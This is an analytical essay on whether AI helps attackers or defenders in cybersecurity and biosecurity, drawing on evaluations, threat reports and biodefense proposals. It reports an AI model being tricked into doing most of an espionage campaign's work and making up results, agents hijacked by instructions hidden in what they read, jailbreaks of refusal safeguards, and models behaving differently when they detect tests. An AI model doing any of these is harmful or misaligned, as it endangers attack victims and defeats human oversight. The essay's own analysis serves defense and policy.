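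AI has shortened the search for flaws more than any other step. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Microsoft had fixed over 5,100 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month the year before. Epoch AI found a spike in reported flaws across 21 notable organizations and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it.

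Attackers can search the same way, and they can skip most of the steps that follow. If an attacker's AI suggests a flaw that doesn't exist, the attack fails and the attacker tries another. Maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers, have to check every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

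Once a flaw is public, users have to install the patch before attackers reach them. In August 2026, an attacker began a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after two of its flaws became public. The campaign hit hundreds of organizations. The attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and list the targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

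Administrators delay installing patches to test them first, because a bad patch can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April Windows update that could make some servers restart repeatedly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Customers who do so are exposed to attack for less time but run a greater risk of installing a bad patch.

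Old equipment is harder to protect, and some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. In November, the firewall maker SonicWall urged customers to replace an older generation of its products immediately, but a small town may not be able to afford replacements.

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 in 2026 by mid-November, and only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Administrators who can't install every patch can fix those flaws first, and the government gave its own agencies three days to fix one of them. But a flaw is listed only after attackers have used it, so the list doesn't help the first victims.

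### What the strongest models can do

AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network is one of the most informative public tests of hacking ability. GLM-5.2 could not finish it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

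In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that simulation's ordinary office network.

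AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and their performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. However, the simulations start with the attacker already inside a network that nobody is defending, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks. The tests leave out detection, which in Lohn's models is what stops attackers who learn from their failures.

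AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is growing, using the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the newest models are very uncertain.

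Two later events suggest that the danger extends beyond simulations. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in September the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capabilities under its safety framework. The break-in is better evidence of what models can do to a real company, since the Critical rating is the developer's own judgment. Neither event shows how often such a model would beat a well-prepared defender.

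### What defenders did with first access

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as high or critical severity. OpenAI also has a program for defenders, called Daybreak.

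Progress has been slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. As of November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629.

On May 22, the same dashboard had listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share then doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500.

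Critics think even these figures make the project look better than it is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a September analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. In November, Garrity counted just 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Even by Anthropic's own count, about seven of every eight reported flaws still had no known patch, though many of the reports were recent and the backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests.

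Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, without having to send a report to a stranger and wait for an answer. Paying open-source maintainers, or giving them engineers, may therefore protect more people than finding another 10,000 flaws.

The backlog of thousands of unpatched flaws also gives attackers an opportunity, because they can find the same flaws without seeing Anthropic's list. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. Such overlap helps defenders only if they patch quickly.

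A post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. If the post is right, holding back one model gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic believes. AISI's results support Anthropic's view of the model's skill at long attacks, but they don't compare how well models find flaws in real software. In any case, GLM-5.3 had almost matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test by August, when most of the open-source work was still to be done.

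### What attackers have done with AI

The first well-documented large campaign was carried out by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 targets in September 2025, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

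The operators claimed to work for security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, one to four hours of AI work required only two to ten minutes from a person, so a single operator could in principle supervise more than 20 intrusions at once. But Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.

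This case is some evidence for the claim about defenders. A well-funded group using one of the best models available got into only a few of its targets, as far as Anthropic could tell, and Anthropic noticed and banned its accounts. But Anthropic could do so only because the group was using a closed model through those accounts instead of running an open-weight one.

In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to The Next Web, the group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but defenders discovered it early enough to prevent that.

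More people also seem to be capable of skilled hacking now. Anthropic's next major threat report, which CyberScoop summarizes, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

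Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, thinks governments still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. The two views may be compatible, since a long operation also needs money, patience and people who know the target. According to WDBO, Anthropic cautions that it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones.

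Attackers have also started to remove people from the process. In September, Google's researchers had not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous attacks against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, they described a system that works out which flaws new patches fix, then writes and launches exploits without human help. The server hosting it also held data stolen from victims, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

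NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many organizations the attacker had hit, or establish that the system's exploits were used to steal the data. The system relied on flaws that already had patches, so prompt updating would have stopped it. Google found that attack tools of this kind are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier.

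Some attackers steal computing power by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running AI models at the victim's expense, in some cases for more than $100,000 a day. This weakens the assumption that a small group can use only the computing power it can afford. But a victim who notices the bill can cut off access, and the worst reported losses, about $1 million, are tiny compared with what large defenders spend.

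So far, AI has mostly helped attackers work faster and hit more targets, particularly organizations that are slow to install patches. None of these cases was a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about attackers who want to cause destruction, because spies and thieves usually want their victims' computers to keep working.

### Will software end up favoring defense?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to help cyberdefenders more than attackers in the long run. He blames much of today's insecurity on incentives. Companies earn money from new features, while other people often suffer the harm from a security flaw. His counterexample is TeX, a typesetting program whose creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, so that almost none remain. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose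 between features and security.

AI could also help with the slow last step. Barak imagines a small business or charity using AI agents as its security staff, installing patches and watching for intruders day and night. This would address the delays of 2026 better than another tool for finding flaws. It also explains why he wants companies and governments to put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers.

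Buterin expects a similar outcome in *My response to AI 2027*. If everyone has good tools for finding bugs, developers can run them on every change before release. An attacker would then be searching for flaws that an equally good tool had missed. Developers could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Buterin accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would do well for a while.

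He still expects some flaws to survive. People may fail to specify what they want a program to do, and companies may spend their savings on more features in software that isn't critical to security. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive, where the requirement is simply that no attacker gains control. Part of his evidence is a survey, compiled by an AI system, that shows bug rates falling, assuming the best security techniques are used. That is weak evidence about the software in an average hospital, and he admits that he is more optimistic than many experts.

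Many security failures don't involve a flaw in the victim's code. In October, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that an Indian company had generated secret keys so badly that one was the number 4. Anyone with such a key could have impersonated any website to software that trusted the company. Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours of the report and Mozilla within three, but Hackaday expects the problem to last much longer in non-browser software.

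Shared suppliers are another weakness. In November, an attacker put malicious code on the websites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and CNN, through a single company whose testing tool they all used. This complicates Barak's hope that many different systems might become easier to protect if they shared a layer of AI that developers could keep secure and update for all of them at once. An attacker who got into that layer might reach all of those systems too.

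Attackers can trick the AI agents themselves by hiding instructions in what the agents read. Barak thinks agents will become more resistant with time. However, in one study, agents retrained on a larger collection of such attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

Barak and Buterin make a good case for software that a capable owner maintains and can update quickly. Their case is much less convincing for old equipment and neglected networks, which could remain vulnerable for decades. The 20-flaw example also suggests that defenders may go through a bad period before they benefit. If equally thorough searches of the same programs found steadily fewer serious new flaws, that would suggest defenders were getting through it. Microsoft's November batch of nearly 1,100 fixes was smaller than October's record of over 1,400, but one month's drop does not establish a trend.

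### Could a cyberattack bring domination?

Breaking into computers would not by itself give a would-be ruler lasting control over people. Soldiers and police can still act when some of their networks are down. The owners of a hijacked system can disconnect it, restore their data and look for the culprit. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iranian centrifuges, but it did not give the United States and Israel control over Iran.

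Attacking everyone at once is also difficult, because people use different software and equipment. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Java4Shell, a serious flaw in the widely used Java software that researchers disclosed in November, affected only certain versions running on certain processors. Suppose a would-be ruler had to disable the nuclear command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states and had an independent 50% chance with each. The chance of disabling all nine would be 0.5^9, or about 0.2%. It would be higher if several systems shared a vulnerable component.

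A cyberattack is more likely to help someone who already has other kinds of power. A general could cut off communications during the first hours of a coup, or a state could try to disable an enemy's warning systems before a first strike. Both would have armed forces ready to exploit the confusion. A criminal gang with the same hacking skills could steal money or secrets, but it would have no way to govern the country it had disrupted.

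Destruction requires less. Shutting off a country's power and water for weeks could kill many people, and the Cooling Tower result suggests that AI is getting better at attacking industrial systems. But engineers can operate some equipment by hand and replace what breaks, and malicious software doesn't spread from person to person. Someone who wanted to kill a large share of humanity would probably need a weapon that harms people directly, and might use a cyberattack mainly to hinder the response to that weapon.

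## Test biology: what an attacker could do

The strongest objection to the claim about defenders comes from biology. Amodei points out that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, which they rarely do, the agent will do much of its damage before they can stop it.

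Suppose an attack infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every three days. The total reaches about 100,000 after a month and 100 million after two. The defenders' task grows every day without any further work by the attacker.

Better AI doesn't automatically cancel this advantage. An AI system might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, make billions of doses and persuade the public to take them. That takes much longer than patching a billion computers, which a software company can do overnight. Defenders also can't just copy the attacker, because releasing a second virus would not protect anyone from the first. They need a different measure that works in time. Amodei thinks new technology could eventually shift the balance toward defense, but until then he expects prevention to matter most.

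This advantage mainly helps someone who wants destruction, and only if they can make and release such an agent, which has so far been very difficult.

### What holds attackers back

An attacker needs materials, laboratory skill, a way to produce enough of the agent and a way to deliver it, and must avoid getting caught. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that the many hard steps in an attack protect the public. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance. AI helps a lot with research and planning but much less with physical work, so Olvera expects an unskilled attacker's overall odds to stay extremely low.

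The attacker's overall chance of success depends on how many steps AI improves. Making one of the seven steps certain to work would only raise it from 0.8% to 1.6%, while raising every step from 50% to 70% would bring it to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step and that the steps are independent. But a patient group can repeat a failed step, and people skilled enough for one step are more likely to manage the others.

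Laboratory skill is hard to get from written instructions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale as saying that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. When an experiment fails, working out why usually takes experience.

Delivery is another obstacle, and researchers know less about how AI might affect it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for biological risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) that the operational side of these weapons is less well understood. Most evaluations look at design and production in a laboratory, so they could miss ways AI could help with the rest of an attack.

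The need for secrecy makes the group's work harder. Suppliers may question a strange order, neighbors may notice a makeshift laboratory, and an accident could put a member in the hospital. A group that avoids suppliers and outside experts for fear of discovery also loses their help.

Few people with the skill to carry out a biological attack seem to want to. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and that with so few cases it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

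The good record of trained biologists is weak evidence that the danger would stay small if many more people had their abilities. Even if the motive to attack is very rare, someone among 100 million people would probably have it.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and tried for years to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. Amodei thinks contagious agents were beyond its abilities.

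The cult could make sarin, a chemical weapon, but failed to deliver even that effectively. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release it. According to Transformer, the cult's original plan for the Tokyo subway attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands of people instead of 14. AI might have helped the cult with this kind of planning, but the cult would still have needed people able to carry out the plan.

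The Soviet Union had far more time, staff and protection. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people and produced working weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

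The Soviet program could survive mistakes that would have destroyed Aum, because its scientists could retry a failed batch the next year and the police guarded its laboratories rather than raiding them. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo suggests that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons.

A state can also train its own virologists and make its own DNA, so it doesn't depend on a chatbot or a commercial supplier. AI could still let a smaller state run a program that once needed a superpower's staff. But a state has more to lose than a cult from infection at home or retaliation, unless its government thinks it can protect its population and hide its responsibility.

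### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI's help increases someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift looks large on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks, those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

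AI often scored higher alone than when novices used it. Hindustan Times reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% alone. The novices evidently didn't get all the help the models could provide, and they may do better with practice or better software.

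But answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do experiments in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

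Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and taught participants only safety and how to use AI. Their main measure was how many of them completed the three core tasks.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
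| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, cautions that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on such small numbers. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fairly good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

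The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and more than a doubling. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, so the gains did not multiply from task to task as they did in the seven-step example.

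Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* (November 2026), also found frequent errors and concluded that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because a better model can correct wrong advice more easily than it can give someone hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

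The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. They didn't have to produce large quantities, deliver anything or hide from the police. But a real attacker could spend years on the work, study at home and ask other people for help, so the trial was harder in those ways.

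The models are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst the newest systems could do, especially if people connect those systems to specialized biology software or automated laboratories.

We learn even less from the trial about people who already have training. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. AI is more likely to enable an attack by an angry virologist who can do most of the work and recognize a wrong answer.

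### What developers concluded from their own tests

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one, or when they can no longer rule out that it has. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company then released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that without safeguards, models were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology training, make a biological weapon from start to finish.

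OpenAI reached a similar view. In December 2025, it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the same level of protection as Opus 4. Anthropic did not think the model needed the next level, but it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

These statements don't contradict the laboratory trial, because a company adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger, while the trial looked for a measurable difference in what people achieved. Anthropic's doubling or tripling also came from its own tests, and does not show that a real attacker would be two or three times as likely to succeed.

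Companies also have reasons to judge their models generously or to exaggerate their power, so outside tests are better evidence than company announcements. But even outside tests can mislead, because models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. Anthropic also says that governments keep much of the information about likely attackers secret, which limits how well a company can judge what difference its models would make.

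### Can DNA suppliers stop an attack?

Many plans would require synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from commercial suppliers. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (July 2026), explains from inside the industry how suppliers screen orders. They compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning away a customer, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

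Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for DNA related to a toxin and a virus from a past pandemic, and 36 filled them. A skilled person could have made the virus from the DNA supplied. According to a news report on the website of UNMC, a medical center in Nebraska, the test examined screening practices as of October 2023, and some suppliers may have improved since then.

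Better software alone would not have fixed the problem, because the suppliers had no legal duty to refuse. Edison and colleagues want US rules on dangerous pathogens to cover parts of a genetic sequence as well as the whole.

AI could also make dangerous DNA orders harder to recognize. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxic proteins so that screening software might miss them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* quotes Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who said the new versions could keep the toxins' structure and "potentially their function". A protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a living body, and a toxin does not spread from person to person. The study is therefore better evidence of a weakness in screening than of an easy way to cause a pandemic.

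An attacker needs DNA that both escapes screening and works as intended. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models could design DNA that met either requirement, but none could reliably meet both at once.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). On November 5, the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and use screening software that a federal agency has verified. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the rules take full effect in October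 2027 and that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants, so the threat of losing one would probably not deter them. NTI warns that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover DNA-making machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). However, foreign suppliers may adopt screening voluntarily to keep selling to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks such market pressure could spread screening without a treaty.

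### Safeguards inside the models

Because users can sometimes jailbreak a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, Anthropic also uses a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei says these classifiers have generally resisted even sophisticated attempts to get around them. For some models, they add close to 5% to the cost of answering users, and he worries that competition will push some companies to save money by removing them.

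Classifiers do not help once someone can run a model on their own computers. Manheim suggests that developers could instead leave detailed knowledge about infectious diseases out of the training data. This would protect open-weight models too, at least until someone trained the knowledge back in. It would also make the models less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, although Manheim suspects the protection is worth that loss.

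Specialized biological design tools need separate safeguards. They predict the structure of proteins or design new ones, and they could matter more than chatbots to someone who wanted to create a biological agent unlike any in nature. Most are open source and have no safeguards. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found the tools with the most potential for misuse to be at least as openly available as the harmless ones. Amateurs find these tools difficult to use, but Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre, expects that within a few years AI agents will run them and explain the results.

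*Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses could help doctors treat infections. The result doesn't show that AI can design a virus that would spread among people, which would be much harder to predict and test.

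RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, and recommends several layers. If model safeguards stopped 80% of attempts, DNA screening stopped 80% of the rest and the police stopped half of what remained, 2% would get through. But someone with an open-weight model and a supplier that doesn't screen avoids the first two layers, and would have a 50% chance of getting past the police. A state program can avoid all three, so preventing a state attack depends mainly on intelligence, treaties and the threat of retaliation.

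## Test biology: whether AI-accelerated biodefense could stop an engineered pandemic

If an attacker gets past the model safeguards, the DNA suppliers and the police, defenders have to limit the damage after the release. They may not know what the agent is, or even that anyone has released one. Health agencies usually prepare by listing the viruses they consider most dangerous and developing vaccines for them one by one. This approach suits natural outbreaks, but an attacker can pick an agent that isn't on the list.

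Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity, and his co-authors have proposed a defense meant to work even against unanticipated agents. Its four pillars are protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilization, detection that needs no prior knowledge of the agent, and rapid medical countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs, antibodies and tests. The first three exploit limits that every agent faces. An agent has to enter people's bodies to harm them, and it can't cause a catastrophe without spreading widely enough for someone to detect it.

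The first three pillars are meant to keep people alive, and power and water running, until the fourth is ready. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

### Why a fast vaccine may still be too late

An outbreak grows when the reproduction number (*R*), the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is above 1. If each round of infections takes five days, one case leads to *R*^(days/5) cases in the latest round. After 100 days, or 20 rounds, an *R* of 3 gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion cases, though in practice the virus would have begun to run out of people to infect by then. An *R* of 1.5 gives about 3,300.

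Developers can't start on a vaccine until someone notices the outbreak. The table below shows the number of cases in the latest round when the first doses become available, assuming detection takes 30 days.

| First doses available | *R* = 3 | *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days after detection | Nearly everyone reachable | 38,000 |
| 50 days after detection | 43 million | 660 |

Halving the development time helps a lot, but halving *R* helps more. Vaccinating people also takes time. At 40 million doses a day, giving one dose to each of 8 billion people would take 200 days, and a vaccine usually takes a week or more after injection to give much protection.

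An attacker might begin with 100 infections instead of one, which multiplies these figures by 100 until the virus runs out of people to infect. But if measures already in place hold *R* at 0.8, those 100 cases lead to only about 400 more, however long the vaccine takes. Defenders should therefore prioritize what they can install or stockpile before an attack.

### Masks for essential workers

The airways are the hardest route into the body to protect. Wealthy countries have largely stopped waterborne diseases, but they still have respiratory pandemics. Snyder-Beattie et al. compare five kinds of equipment by protection factor, which measures how much they reduce the particles a wearer inhales. A protection factor of 100 means one particle in 100 gets through.

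| Equipment | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Respirator with a powered air supply | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air tank | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

They prefer the reusable respirator, a rubber-like mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. The filters last six months in use, and the respirator keeps for more than ten years in storage. They cite estimates that the United States would need to protect 12–45 million workers to keep its infrastructure from collapsing while everyone else stayed at home. They think 30 million respirators might cost less than $500 million, or about $17 each, which is below the usual price, although some manufacturers claim to make them for under $5.

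If other countries needed respirators for the same share of their people, the world would need about 700 million. At $17 each, they would cost around $12 billion, not counting storage and delivery.

When two people both wear respirators with a protection factor of 100, the factors multiply, and only one particle in 10,000 passes from one person to the other. This requires masks that also filter exhaled air, which some models don't do. People also have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need safe places to do both.

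Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors expect people to wear the masks properly if infection means certain death. That seems plausible, but people might be less careful with a disease that kills 2% of those it infects, which could still kill up to 160 million people worldwide.

AI adds little to this part of biodefense. It might help engineers design a cheaper mask or help officials plan deliveries, but governments can already buy respirators that work. The main obstacle is paying for a stockpile that may sit unused for a decade.

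### Clean air and safe buildings

Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air depends on how quickly these measures remove it. If ventilation replaces the room's air twice an hour, adding filters that clean as much air as six more replacements raises the total from two to eight and cuts the virus in the air to a quarter of its previous level. These measures do much less to protect someone standing face to face with an infected person.

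Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light that damages viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates human skin, so people can stay in a room while the lamps are on. Building owners can install them with little renovation. Companies already sell them, but few buildings have them.

Another option is triethylene glycol, a chemical that the natural gas industry uses. Its vapor seems to kill germs in the air and on surfaces and to be very safe to breathe, though Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors want more studies. They say the United States makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, so officials could divert existing supplies in an emergency instead of building new factories.

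They also suggest that people could improvise. Household insulation might serve as a filter, a furnace fan could push clean air into a room, and running a small electric current through salt water makes a disinfectant. They want a randomly chosen group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks so that it cuts contamination from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They would spend $5–10 million a year to find out whether this is possible.

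An AI assistant could help by adapting the instructions to whatever building and materials people have. But nobody has shown that untrained people can reach that standard, and a badly sealed room could give them false confidence.

### Detection without knowing the agent

The usual laboratory test for a virus, PCR, copies a genetic sequence that the tester already knows. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs, so it can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. But if only one fragment in a billion comes from the new virus, a laboratory has to read 10 billion fragments to see it about ten times.

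Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors want a system that detects an outbreak at least a month before most of the world's population would catch the disease. If cases double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, so somebody would have to recognize the outbreak when about 0.1% of people had caught it. They think a first version of the system would cost less than $100 million a year.

That standard is fairly lenient, because 0.1% of the world's population is 8 million people. A month's warning is long enough to hand out masks, but much too short for a new vaccine. Going from one case to 8 billion takes about 33 doublings, or 99 days, so 100 days' warning would require recognizing the outbreak from its first case.

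AI can speed up the work of deciding which of the many unfamiliar sequences in a city's sewage are dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They argue that if AI can redesign an agent to evade screening, comparable AI should be able to recognize the result, since checking something is usually easier than creating it. Their argument depends on someone collecting and sequencing the samples.

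An outbreak in 2026 shows how slow detection can be without such a system. In late April, health workers in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo noticed unusual fevers. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. *The next Ebola outbreak is predictable*, by the consultancy Dalberg, says confirming this took four weeks, by which point cases had appeared in three provinces and in Uganda's capital. Four weeks is probably a slight overestimate, since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in mid-May. Even in three weeks, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow 128-fold.

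### From a genetic sequence to a protected population

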